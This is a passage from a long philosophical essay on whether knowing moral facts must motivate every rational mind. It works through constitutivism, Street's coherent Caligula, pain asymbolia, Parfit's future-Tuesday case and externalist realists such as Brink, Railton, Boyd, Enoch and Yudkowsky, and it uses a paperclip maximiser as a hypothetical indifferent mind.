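This is a good reply to anyone who tries to argue his way out of agency. *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) accepts that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but objects that the usual reply overlooks shmagents who are not yet agents when they consider whether to become one. Ferrero would say that anyone who can consider this is already an agent. Whether he is right depends on what agency requires. Comparing options may well make someone an agent in a thin sense, but it is much less clear that it requires her to value humanity.

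*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems possible, since a man may have had no good reason to become a father and still have reasons to look after his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

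All this matters more for whether Karl *should* care than for whether a mind like his could exist. Ferrero accepts that beings completely indifferent to agency can exist. He says only that they can't challenge constitutivism in an argument, and that we have no grounds to expect their lives to resemble ours. If the paperclip maximiser is one of these beings, his reply gives us no reason to expect it to hesitate over the hedgehogs.

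### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He makes no mistakes in logic, chooses effective means, and has no conflicting desires. Sharon Street discussed the case in a 2009 paper. She holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values together with the facts, so she concludes that this Caligula has most reason to torture people.

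Most people find this very hard to accept. Street argues that it becomes less shocking once we imagine Caligula in enough detail. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually also want things like friendship or admiration, which often conflict with their cruelty. A Caligula with no such conflicts would be much stranger than any human tyrant, and more like a visitor from another planet. We would also have every reason to lock him up, because our reasons depend on our values, not his.

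Philosophers who disagree with Street need to say what mistake Caligula is making. Smith would have to say that Caligula's desires would change if he had more information and unified them better, but he already seems well informed and his desires could hardly be more unified. Korsgaard would say that Caligula is committed to valuing his victims' humanity because he values his own. To avoid that conclusion, he has to reject a step in her argument. A moral realist could say that the victims' pain is a reason for him to stop and that he fails to respond to it. That may be true, but it is not an independent argument that he is irrational.

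Perhaps nobody could be both coherent and like Caligula, and we overlook the contradiction because we have imagined him only in outline. But showing this requires identifying two of his attitudes that conflict. His case is also compatible with the narrower claim that anyone who knows a moral fact is moved by it. Street does not think there are moral facts independent of everyone's values, so on her view he is not ignoring one that he knows. His case instead challenges the idea that a mind can reach moral concern just by becoming more coherent.

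### Testing definitions of "rational"

We could exclude Caligula by defining a rational agent as someone who, among other things, cares about morality. "Every rational agent is moved by moral facts" would then have no counterexamples, but only because we would call anyone who wasn't moved irrational. The table applies the same test to some other definitions.

| What a rational agent is | Does the definition mention morality? | Could Caligula be one? |
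|---|---|---|
| Someone who takes effective means to her ends | No | Yes |
| Someone informed and coherent, as in Smith's analysis | No | Yes, unless all such agents converge |
| Someone in conscious control of what she does, as in Velleman's account of action | No | Yes |
| Someone who follows through on what choosing commits her to, as Korsgaard understands it | No | Not if Korsgaard's argument succeeds |
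| Someone who cares about doing what is right | Yes | No |

Velleman argues that we can't solve the problem by defining a rational person as someone inclined to do whatever she has reason to do. Hardly anyone would reject that definition, but it doesn't tell us what counts as a reason. He compares it to sending someone on a hunt for "the quarry" without saying what the quarry is. He reads Kant as trying to get by with a more modest instruction, to act on any consideration except those that could not be reasons without contradiction. That instruction has some content, but Karl's policy of burning brush without checking it first seems to comply.

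We also can't learn which minds can exist, or what they can do, by defining rationality to include moral concern. Calling Caligula irrational because he enjoys others' suffering doesn't make him any worse at planning. If someone were deciding how far to trust a powerful stranger, being told that all *rational* strangers are kind would help her only if she had some other way to find out whether this one was rational.

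To be informative, the claim that moral facts must move every rational agent needs a definition of a rational agent that doesn't mention morality, and an argument that moral facts will move anyone who meets it. One such argument would show that moral indifference makes a mind fail at something it is already trying to do, as a mind that believes that 2 + 2 = 5 fails when it buys more wire than it needs. Karl's indifference to the hedgehogs would have to lead him to a false prediction, a self-defeating plan, or two attitudes he could not consistently hold together. Smith and Korsgaard have both looked for a conflict between attitudes, but Karl can still reject the step from his own case to everyone else's without any obvious inconsistency.

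## Pain as a test case

Universalists need only find some facts that motivate every mind that knows them, and pain is probably their best candidate. Suppose Karl burns his fingers on a match. He drops it and runs to the tap without needing to be persuaded. He seems to know that the pain is bad just by knowing what it is like, and that knowledge seems to be enough to move him.

It is tempting to add that he would care about the hedgehogs' pain too if he truly understood it. But three claims are easy to run together here:

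- Feeling pain moves whoever feels it.
- Knowing that one will feel pain moves whoever knows it.
- Knowing that another creature is in pain moves whoever knows it.

Karl's burnt fingers are evidence that feeling pain motivates people. They are much weaker evidence that knowing about pain does, since a newborn can be in pain without knowing any facts about it. And the case against lighting the brush pile depends on the hedgehogs' pain, not Karl's.

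### Pain as bad in itself

The American philosopher Irwin Goldstein argued in *Pleasure and pain* (1989) that all pain is bad in itself. *Pain's Evils* argues instead that some pains are intrinsically good. In *The Magnetism of the Good and Ethical Realism*, Goldstein answers Mackie by explaining why people avoid what is bad. First, being bad partly consists in giving people a reason to avoid it. Second, intelligent creatures tend to want what they have reason to want, just as they tend to believe what they have evidence for. They rarely need to deliberate. If mosquitoes are biting you in the woods, you want to leave without first considering the merits of staying.

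On this account, bad things repel us partly because of something about us, so their power to repel us is not queer. Goldstein accepts that a sentient being could, in principle, be indifferent to pleasure, pain, mutilation and death. He therefore defends moral realism by giving up the universalist claim that knowing a fact can motivate every possible mind.

Thomas Nagel tried to shift the burden of proof in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nearly everyone has the impression that it is bad to have an experience one intensely dislikes. Nagel thought we should not dismiss this as a shared illusion without some positive reason.

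Sharon Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, took the idea much further in her dissertation under Nagel, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008). She holds that badness *is* a feeling. In her view, pain, fear and despair share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as badness, and we get our idea of intrinsic badness from feeling it. We don't need a strange faculty to detect it, because it is part of our own experience. Hewitt also answers Hare, who could see no difference between a world with objective values and one without them. If badness is a feeling, people would notice its absence, because toothache would no longer feel awful.

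Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, makes the more cautious claim that a severely painful experience gives the person having it *evidence* that the experience is bad in some way. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith grants that people are unusually sure that pain is bad. But he doubts that this conviction comes from a better source than their other moral convictions, one that escapes the usual problems about how anyone could know moral facts.

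Even if pain's badness were only a projection of our dislike, universalists could still be right that pain motivates everyone who feels it.

### Pain that does not bother people

Some people say that they are in pain but don't mind. Patients who take morphine or oxycodone often report that the drug mainly made them stop caring about the pain, rather than removing it. Doctors have heard similar reports from people who have had lobotomies and from people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain.

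Pain asymbolia is rarer and usually follows damage around the insular cortex, deep in the folds at the side of the brain. People with the condition recognise that they are in pain but appear indifferent to it, and they may also ignore visual and verbal threats. They differ from people born unable to feel pain. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, rightly says that this inability should not make anyone doubt that pain is essentially unpleasant, because it involves no pain at all.

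The philosopher Nikola Grahek brought asymbolia to other philosophers' attention. He thought that ordinary pain has several components and that people with asymbolia have "pain without painfulness". If he is right, universalists can narrow their claim to say that *unpleasant* pain motivates whoever feels it.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015), Colin Klein argues instead that people with asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He links the condition to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. On his account, the indifference to pain seen in asymbolia is evidence about the relationship between a pain and the person who has it, and how that relationship can break down, rather than about pain's intrinsic nature.

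Klein's reading is worse for universalists, because it makes pain's power to motivate depend on something else about the mind that feels it. It also explains why someone with asymbolia might ignore a threat that has not yet hurt him. The other reading, on which his pain lacks a component, does not obviously explain this. But both readings may be partly right, since a person who stops caring about his body may also stop finding pain unpleasant.

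The evidence is thin, though. In *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argue that the clinical record does not support the standard view that people with pain asymbolia feel pain without its usual emotional and motivational side. They recommend drawing no strong conclusions until there is better evidence. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) find Griffith and Kind's reasons relatively weak but agree that the dispute is hard to settle. They think it depends on how we should classify the condition, a problem whose history they trace in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*

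Reports from patients on morphine are much easier to find but no less ambiguous. "It doesn't bother me" could mean that the pain is no longer unpleasant, or that it is as unpleasant as ever but the patient doesn't care.

### Whether the unpleasantness is part of the pain

Some philosophers take these cases to show that unpleasantness is a response to pain and not a part of it. Richard Hall argued in 1989 that a person could have the same sensations as when she burns herself without finding them unpleasant, so their unpleasantness must consist in her disliking them. Korsgaard observed that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can make pain less horrible. She thought the sensations stay the same while our inclination to fight them changes.

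Street turned this into a dilemma for realists. If a sensation can be a pain even when we don't react against it, someone could enjoy pain, and a realist would have to call it bad even for him. If a sensation counts as pain only when we react against it, its badness depends on our attitudes.

Hewitt agrees that the sensation can occur without the reaction, as seems to happen on morphine. But she argues that the reaction is itself a feeling, and that it is bad whatever we think of it. A burning sensation alone would be neutral. This is a good answer to Street, because it makes the badness of pain depend on a reaction but not on a judgment about that reaction.

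It doesn't explain why the bad feeling must move anyone. Austen Clark holds that painfulness is only a disposition to avoid the sensation. To show that there is a feeling as well, Hewitt collects cases in which feeling and behaviour separate:

- People whose spinal cords are severed may pull a leg away from something harmful, in what looks like a deliberate escape, and report no pain.
- In experiments by C. W. Sem-Jacobsen, a woman with electrodes in her brain smiled and laughed when he stimulated a supposed pleasure region. One day she became angry and said that she did not enjoy it at all.
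- Hewitt also imagines a paralysed man who has no idea that his actions could affect what he feels. He can't escape from his pain or even think about escaping, but it seems that he could still feel how bad it is.

These cases support Hewitt against Clark but pose a problem for universalists. If the bad feeling is separate from the tendency to avoid it, some mind might have the feeling without the tendency. Hewitt suspects that the two are closely connected. We could probably swap our sensations of red and yellow and still recognise bananas, but she doubts that we could swap feeling good and feeling bad and go on as before. She admits that she has no detailed account of why.

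Universalists could still define "unpleasant" so that a feeling counts only if it moves the person who has it. But this would only make their claim true by definition, like building moral concern into the word "rational".

### Pain on a future Tuesday

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom used this example to show that an irrational agent could still plan well. The man minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes, but beforehand he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

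Parfit thought this man was irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to care less about agony. Most people would agree, but that doesn't help universalists. If the man is possible at all, he knows that he will be in agony, remembers from other Tuesdays what agony is like, and still isn't motivated to avoid it.

Street defended him, as she had the coherent Caligula, on the grounds that his values could fit together. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her two ways of understanding the case, in which his preferences change at midnight. Before Tuesday he arranges for the agony to fall on that day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. This would be a miserable way to live, but he need not hold two conflicting attitudes at the same time.

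If instead he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, it is doubtful that he is in agony. According to the 2009 post, Street has left out a third possibility. He might, for example, hate the pain while it lasts and still stand by his choice, much as a marathon runner does at the twentieth mile. He would then be less divided than the man whose attitude changes at midnight, but harder to understand because, unlike the runner, he has no purpose.

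In *On What Matters*, Parfit used future agony against subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what she wants. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivists cannot account for this reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the second. A subjectivist might say that anyone in agony will want it to stop, and that this later desire gives her a reason now to avoid the agony. But even if Parfit is right, he has shown only that the man has a *reason* to avoid Tuesday's agony, and the man may still feel no inclination to change the date.

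Ordinary people have a milder version of the same peculiarity. In another of Parfit's examples, you wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are extremely painful. Most of us would hope to have had the long one already. The ten hours of agony would be just as much ours, yet knowing about them hardly troubles us once they are over. How a known pain affects us seems to depend partly on how our minds treat time.

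### Other people's pain

Nagel imagined a case in which you are in a hospital burn ward. You want morphine, and so does the man in the next bed, who says he hopes you will both get some. If pain gave a reason only to the person who had it, his hope for you would be puzzling. You would have to look for some benefit to him, such as no longer being kept awake by your groans. Nagel found this absurd. He thought that we can think about a severe pain without considering whose it is, and that it seems no less dreadful when we do.

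Hewitt argues that the feeling of badness doesn't refer to any particular person. When you are in pain, you feel that it ought not to be happening, and so that anyone who can help, not only you, has some reason to stop it. Rachels likewise concludes that each of us has as much basic reason to promote other people's well-being as our own.

Hewitt supports this with Parfit's work on personal identity. In one of Parfit's thought experiments, surgeons replace some of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. He survives if they replace a few and doesn't if they replace them all, but there is no plausible point in between at which he suddenly stops being Parfit. Hewitt infers that no deep fact makes a future pain *yours*, and that it would be arbitrary for pain to give reasons only to the person who will feel it. But the same belief could instead weaken someone's concern for his own future. If Karl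 came to believe that no deep fact connected him to the man who will be cold in January, he might start caring about the hedgehogs, or he might stop caring about that man and no longer buy firewood for him.

All of these arguments are about reasons. Hewitt says that other people's pain may fail to move even an entirely rational agent if nothing he already cares about leads him to be concerned for them. She also observes that our own experiences generally move us most. Her theory connects pain and value about as closely as any theory could, but she does not claim that knowing about another's pain moves everyone.

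We should expect this if *having* a pain is what motivates us. Karl has a pain when he burns his fingers, but when he learns that the hedgehogs will burn, he gets only a belief about pain, and he can have that belief without hurting.

A universalist might answer that Karl doesn't fully know what the hedgehogs will suffer until he has imagined it vividly, and that vividly imagining pain is unpleasant. That is often true of people. But if imagining the hedgehogs' pain hurts Karl, it gives him a motive to end *his own* discomfort, which he can do by moving the pile, or by lighting it and thinking about something else. To prefer moving it, he would also need to care about the hedgehogs.

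### Minds that have never felt pain

According to Hewitt, nobody could explain felt badness to a mind that had never experienced it, just as nobody could explain colour to someone blind from birth. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a later statement of her view, adds that such a mind might want some things and avoid others but would have no idea what it is for something to be bad in itself.

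If so, a paperclip maximiser that has never felt anything unpleasant does not know the relevant fact, so it is not a counterexample to universalism. Universalists can also test whether a mind understands the fact without relying on what it wants, by asking whether it has ever suffered.

But the test may exclude too much. A woman born unable to feel pain can learn from other people that burns hurt, and it would be odd to deny that she knows it is wrong to burn a child. Hewitt can reply that the woman has felt grief or fear, and so has experienced the same badness in another form. A mind without any unpleasant feelings is harder to judge. It could learn from testimony that burning hurts hedgehogs and that hurting them is wrong. If that counts as knowledge, the mind might know that lighting the pile is wrong and have no motivation to refrain. If it doesn't count, universalists have protected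 their claim by limiting it to minds that can suffer.

Karl is one of those minds. His fingers still hurt, so he knows what a burn is like, and he can believe that the hedgehogs will feel something similar but much worse. The example of pain does not show that this belief would stop him from striking a second match.

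## Moral realism without a necessary link to motivation

Karl can know that there are four hedgehogs in the brush pile without caring about them. The claim is true because four hedgehogs are there, and he has good evidence because he looked, whatever he wants. Externalist moral realists think moral knowledge works in much the same way, so Karl can know that lighting the pile is wrong without being motivated to leave it unlit. They have to explain what the wrongness consists in, how anyone finds out about it, and why people who find out usually care.

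Hume's "sensible knave" breaks promises and steals whenever it suits him. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, supposes that the knave accepts Hume's own view of justice as a virtue directed at the general welfare. The knave can then admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" His schemes depend on telling people who are just from people who only seem to be, so he isn't merely reporting what other people call unjust. He thinks moralists have surrounded justice with myths, for instance that anyone who sees what is just will have a reason to do it. But he still believes that some people are just, as he believes that some people are rich despite the myths surrounding wealth.

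An internalist may reply that the knave knows only a fact about the general welfare and hasn't judged that he *ought* to promote it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what moral facts are. If they are facts about welfare, the knave knows a moral fact without being motivated by it.

### Brink on the amoralist

In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argues that we should take the amoralist seriously. Someone who asks why he should care about morality seems to be asking a real question, and philosophers since Plato have tried to answer it. If internalism were true, the question would be confused, because nobody could recognise a moral demand and be indifferent to it. Brink concludes that the link between moral judgment and motivation is contingent.

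A contingent link between moral judgment and motivation can still be strong. As Sawyer notes, Brink distinguishes the claim that the link is necessary from the claim that it doesn't depend on what morality requires or what people are like. Brink thinks it does depend on these things. Most people feel some sympathy for others and have an interest in getting on with them, so they already have desires that a moral judgment can engage.

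Lenman objects that Brink begs the question. The amoralist is conceivable if and only if externalism is true, so an internalist will not grant that he is conceivable. The objection is fair if Brink is trying to refute internalists, but a realist who only wants to escape Mackie's argument doesn't have to prove that the amoralist is conceivable. Mackie has to show that moral facts would move everyone who knew them, and he hasn't shown this if it is still open whether the amoralist is conceivable.

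Sawyer proposes a compromise, using Mark Greenberg's example of Alice, a libertarian philosopher. Alice decides that fairness is just equality, and that equality doesn't matter. She still identifies fair and unfair procedures as accurately as before, but their fairness no longer motivates her. Sawyer thinks Alice still has the concept of fairness but grasps it incompletely. Perhaps fully grasping a moral concept always motivates, although people can make moral judgments without fully grasping the concepts. We can explain Alice's mistake without mentioning her motives, because she has accepted a false theory about fairness. But Karl need not have accepted any false theory about hedgehogs or about wrongness.

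### Railton's social point of view

Railton begins with what is good for a particular person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie and his circumstances and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, the same facts Lonnie-Plus would rely on. Those facts explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, perks up after drinking clear fluids while Lonnie stays listless, however sure Lonnie is that he needs milk.

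Railton then moves from one person's interests to everyone's. On his account, an act is right, roughly, to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it given full and vivid information and equal weight for the interests of everyone it might affect. He calls this rationality from a social point of view.

Railton, unlike Olson, thinks that moral facts help to explain what happens. Suppose a roof collapses under snow and a builder says that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" helps explain the collapse because it refers to what a roof needs to stay up. Railton thinks that a society that neglects one group's interests is similarly prone to unrest. Morale may fall while everybody still believes the society is just, so their beliefs about justice can't be the whole explanation. A critic could say that the neglect alone explains the unrest and that its wrongness adds nothing.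 Railton would answer that the wrongness *is* a fact about how the society treats people's interests, so there are not two rival explanations.

His account of motivation is much less demanding. He thinks a person's reasons depend on their own ends, and accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right, even though moral requirements still apply to them. He admits that some people will think this doesn't take morality seriously enough. If the hedgehogs' interests count, Karl would be wrong to light the pile, but he might have no reason not to. It is a little odd to ask what an all-knowing hedgehog would want for its ordinary self, but presumably it would not want to burn.

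### Boyd's cluster of human goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) treats goodness as something we learn about by observation. People need food, health, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation these goods support one another, and practices such as democracy and wide access to education help keep them in balance. Boyd calls this balance homeostasis, and thinks moral goodness consists of this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that keep them in balance. An act is good to the extent that it helps people get these goods or strengthens those mechanisms.

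The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes the classic objection to theories of this kind, G. E. Moore's "open question" argument of 1903. If someone defines goodness as whatever promotes human welfare, we can still sensibly ask whether something that promotes welfare is good, so Moore concluded that the definition must be false. Boyd doesn't claim that his account follows from the meaning of "good", just as "Water is H2O" doesn't follow from the meaning of "water". People could therefore sensibly ask Moore's question even if Boyd's account were true. He thinks we learn about goodness partly from social experiments that nobody designed. In his view, people could see the full moral peculiarity of slavery only after the first limited democracies had shown what wider political participation could do.

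Boyd accepts that some non-human thinking system could understand the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them. He finds it hard to see how a realist like him could deny that a human being might be indifferent too. But he also explains why so many philosophers suspect that an indifferent person must be missing something:

1. Normal people find out how others are faring partly by imagining themselves in their place.
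2. Imagining this also makes people pleased or distressed, and so moves them to help.
3. Someone who lacks sympathy will therefore usually be worse at recognising moral facts, as well as less motivated by them.

For Boyd, sympathy provides both moral knowledge and motivation, but this is only a contingent fact about human beings. He allows that some con artists and sociopaths may gain such knowledge without sympathy by relying on a theory of how people work. A paperclip maximiser could do the same.

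This seems a better explanation of the internalist's suspicion than a necessary connection, because it allows for exceptions and indicates where to look for them. It also implies that people without sympathy tend to make more moral mistakes. The small links that Marshall and colleagues found between psychopathy and differences in moral judgment are loosely consistent with this. A more obvious difficulty is that Boyd's cluster contains only *human* goods. To explain why burning the hedgehogs is bad, he would have to add the goods of other animals or show that burning them harms people.

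### Parfit and Enoch

The non-naturalist Derek Parfit thought that many philosophers had confused a reason's normative force with its power to motivate. He described a man who knows he will die young unless he takes some medicine, but who has no motivation to take it even after careful thought. Williams's theory implies that the man may have no reason to take the medicine. Parfit thought he clearly has one, since he would otherwise lose many years of happy life. Whether careful thought would move the man is a psychological fact, and Parfit denied that such facts could make it true that he *ought* to take the medicine.

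If moral facts are outside the natural world, as non-naturalists believe, and have no influence on anyone, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people often believed them and acted on them. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch tries to explain why people would often believe them. Natural selection favoured creatures whose beliefs about value helped them to survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, as Enoch assumes, the beliefs that selection favoured would often be roughly true, although the moral facts never influenced them.

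This account also helps explain moral motivation. Beliefs about value could have helped our ancestors survive only by affecting what they did, so we should expect people to act on them. Enoch need not give moral facts any special power to motivate, because he can say that most people want to do what they have reason to do, and that they rely on their moral beliefs to decide what that is. His opponents will object that he has assumed a claim about value to explain how we know about value. Even if he is entitled to that assumption, his account covers only minds with a history like ours.

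### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

On one version of Yudkowsky's distinction between two-place and one-place functions, "wrong" names a fixed standard that Karl can apply without caring about it. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *The Meaning of Right* by asking how a mind comes to label anything right. He imagines a simple machine for saving children from trains. It searches forward from the actions it could take, marking everything they might lead to, and backward from situations in which the child lives. It has a plan when the two searches meet. For example, if flipping a switch saves the child and pulling a string flips the switch, the backward search marks pulling the string too.

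Yudkowsky thinks that "should" works in people roughly as the backward mark works in the machine. But people care about much more than one child's survival, including happiness, freedom and justice, and arguments can change their minds, so nobody could write the whole computation down.

Yudkowsky denies that this makes moral claims an illusion. Suppose our brains automatically labelled any group of objects with the remainder left after dividing their number by five. A group of 17 would look "remainder-2-ish". We would be wrong to think the remainder was an extra physical property, like electric charge, but 17 objects do have remainder 2, and anyone who said 3 would be mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is similar. If a pill made Nora want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "wrong" names a fixed computation, not whatever Nora wants. A paperclip maximiser could correctly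 work out what is right and still go on making paperclips.

Philosophers and readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky's account is moral realism. It holds that some moral judgments are true and that nobody's opinion makes them true. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* (2014) counts some people who think moral facts depend on human nature as realists, so Yudkowsky probably qualifies. But "right" names the computation it does only because of what human minds are like. Critics want a fact that would show that the paperclip maximiser is mistaken about what to do, and Yudkowsky's account shows only that it is doing wrong by a standard it doesn't use. He accepts this, and asks why we would want to follow a source of morality outside humanity if it told us to kill babies.

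Yudkowsky's account also has a problem when applied to human beings. If the computation includes whatever arguments would eventually persuade the speaker, Nora and her neighbour mean the same thing by "right" only if much the same arguments would persuade them both. He thinks there is good reason to hope that nearly all human beings would agree on a great deal, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

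### Why people are usually moved

Externalists still have to explain why motives reliably follow moral judgments, as they did for Smith's friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that appealing to whatever desire someone happens to have, such as a wish to impress the neighbours, may not be enough. Externalist explanations also face objections besides Smith's charge of fetishism. Tenenbaum (2011) asks how the belief that an act has some natural property could have a special role in motivating people. In *Moral realism*, a review of Brink's book, Copp (1991) argues that Brink can't explain why moral judgments are normative at all.

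Whether a belief about a natural property reliably motivates people depends on the property. Nearly everyone who believes a bridge is about to collapse stays off it because they want to live, and they cross if they learn that it is safe. Brink, Railton and Boyd all connect rightness with how well people's lives go, and most of us care about that to some extent. So when people change a moral judgment because they learn that an act helps or harms someone, we should expect their motives to change too.

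The comparison works less well when someone changes her mind about a principle. Suppose Nora comes to believe that she should keep a promise to a friend even though she could do more good by helping a stranger. She has learned nothing new about who will benefit. Perhaps her upbringing gave her a general desire to act rightly, and that desire motivates her to keep the promise. Copp's objection is harder to answer, because explaining why people are moved does not explain why they *ought* to be. Railton would say that some people have no reason to be moved, an answer that critics like Copp dislike.

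Shankar, in *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge*, objects that the case of the amoralist may help explain why some people don't act on their moral motivation, but not why they would have none. An externalist can answer that a man who has lost all wish to live may have no motivation to stay off the bridge, and that Karl may likewise lack the desire his moral judgment would need in order to motivate him.

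Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a different worry about Timothy Williamson's recent defence of externalist realism. If a good person responds directly to someone in need, she may not have to think about what is right, so it is unclear why anyone should care whether realism is true. Perhaps nobody needs to in simple cases. But when two people need help and Nora can help only one, her sympathy may not settle what to do, and she may want to know which choice is right.

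### A morality that leaves everyone cold

Carlsmith imagines philosophers discovering that the most important thing in the universe is to make helium. Everyone can follow the proof and understands everything else about reality, but helium doesn't appeal to any of them. Externalist realism seems to allow this, which Carlsmith finds alienating because people could understand the truth as fully as possible and still never act on it wholeheartedly. He is more attracted to a realism on which full understanding would always align a person's values with the truth, but admits that it is hard to see how learning a fact could do this.

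Railton (2003) felt a similar pressure when writing about a person's *own* good in *Facts and values*, an essay first published in 1986. He holds that something could hardly be good for a person, in the non-moral sense, if it wouldn't appeal to him at all even when he was rational and informed. That is partly why he asks what Lonnie-Plus would advise. He doesn't put the same condition on moral rightness, because what is right depends on everyone's interests, so there is less reason to expect it to appeal to each person separately. If Karl learns that he ought to move the pile and shrugs, his indifference may show that moving it isn't good for him, but moving it could still be right.

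The naturalists can also rule out the helium case. For Railton and Boyd, rightness consists in meeting interests or needs, and more helium would improve hardly anyone's life. For Yudkowsky, helium could matter that much only if our own moral reasoning led us to that conclusion. All three accept that morality may alienate Karl, but none need worry that it might alienate everyone.

Parfit and Enoch have less protection. They would no doubt call the supposed discovery absurd, but their view of what makes moral claims true doesn't connect those claims with human concerns. If the discovery were genuine, they could say only that something was wrong with our motives. Many people would find that hard to accept, but their reluctance is weak evidence against a fact that, on Parfit and Enoch's view, doesn't depend on us.

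### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam concluded that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, so if we say "Water is H2O" and they say "Water is not H2O", we are not contradicting each other.

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the idea to morality. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise one another, but they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. As a result, a property to do with good consequences guides the use of "right" on Earth, while a property to do with duties guides it there. Suppose that by burning one nest of hedgehogs, someone could stop a fire that would otherwise kill a hundred. Nora says that burning the nest is right, and her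 counterpart, Twin Nora, says that it isn't. The argument goes like this:

1. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to whatever property guides its use in the speaker's community.
2. Different properties guide its use on the two planets.
3. So, if the theory is correct, Nora and Twin Nora are talking about different things and don't disagree.
4. But they do disagree.
5. So the theory is false.

According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons think the Moral Twin Earth argument undercuts "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism". The argument also threatens Yudkowsky's account, since the two planets' moral words would name different computations.

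Boyd's paper suggests one reply. He says that when we translate a foreign language, we recognise its moral words by their connection with human goods and harms. Two cultures may begin with different partial truths about the same goods, and class interests or bad luck may then lead them to opposite conclusions. This is plausible for real cultures but helps less with Moral Twin Earth, because Horgan and Timmons stipulate that a different property guides the moral language there.

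Brink changed the theory of reference instead. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) says he did so because realists like Boyd struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement. On his account, people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever they could justify to one another. Nora and Twin Nora may share that intention and disagree about what satisfies it. But a critic can then describe a third planet whose people use "right" to guide action without having that intention.

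*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* takes its answer from Aristotle. It treats "good" as a word that always needs a noun, so moral goodness is goodness *as a human being*, much as a good knife is good as a knife. The same standard then applies on Earth and Twin Earth if the people on both are human in the relevant sense, but it doesn't obviously extend to a paperclip maximiser.

A naturalist could also accept the third step and deny the fourth. Nora wants to burn the nest and Twin Nora wants to stop her. They can't both succeed, and perhaps we are noticing that practical conflict when we say that they disagree. On this view, neither of them need be mistaken, which many realists would find hard to accept.

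The story does suggest some connection between moral language and motivation. We translate the Twin Earth word as "right" largely because it guides action there, as a communal internalist would expect. But Karl could grow up on either planet, learn to use the word as well as anyone, and still not care. Parfit and Enoch can say that people on both planets are talking about the same non-natural property, but must also explain how either word came to refer to it.

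The five accounts differ much more about what makes moral claims true than about whether knowing them must motivate:

| Account | What makes a moral claim true | How people can know it | Why it moves people when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brink | Natural facts, largely about how well people's lives go | By testing moral beliefs against each other and the rest of what they know | Common human sympathies and interests |
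| Railton | What it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally | By learning from experience what serves people's interests | It serves something the agent already wants |
| Boyd | Facts about a cluster of human goods that support one another | By observation, sympathy and the results of social change | Sympathy, in psychologically normal people |
| Parfit and Enoch | Facts that are not part of the natural world | By reflection, starting from beliefs that Enoch thinks evolution made roughly true | Most people want to do what they have reason to do |
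| Yudkowsky | The result of a fixed computation that "right" names | By working through moral arguments and learning the facts they depend on | Human minds use roughly this computation to choose |

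## What follows for morality if no fact moves every mind

Suppose that for any moral fact there could be someone like Karl, who knew it and didn't care. People sometimes conclude that nothing is really right or wrong. Applied to the brush pile, the argument is:

1. No fact motivates every mind that knows it.
2. If lighting the pile were wrong, the fact that it was wrong would motivate every mind that knew it.
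3. So lighting the pile isn't wrong.

Externalist realists reject the second step. To defend it, someone would have to show that universal motivating force is part of what "wrong" means, so that nothing without it could count as wrong. Showing that people have believed wrongness has this force is not enough, because people can have false beliefs about things that exist. For example, sailors who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales.

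What Berker calls the standard interpretation of Mackie includes the premise that moral terms, by their meaning, refer to something objectively prescriptive. But if "prescriptive" means only that moral facts give people reasons, the premise doesn't imply that those facts motivate anyone.

### Phlogiston and motion

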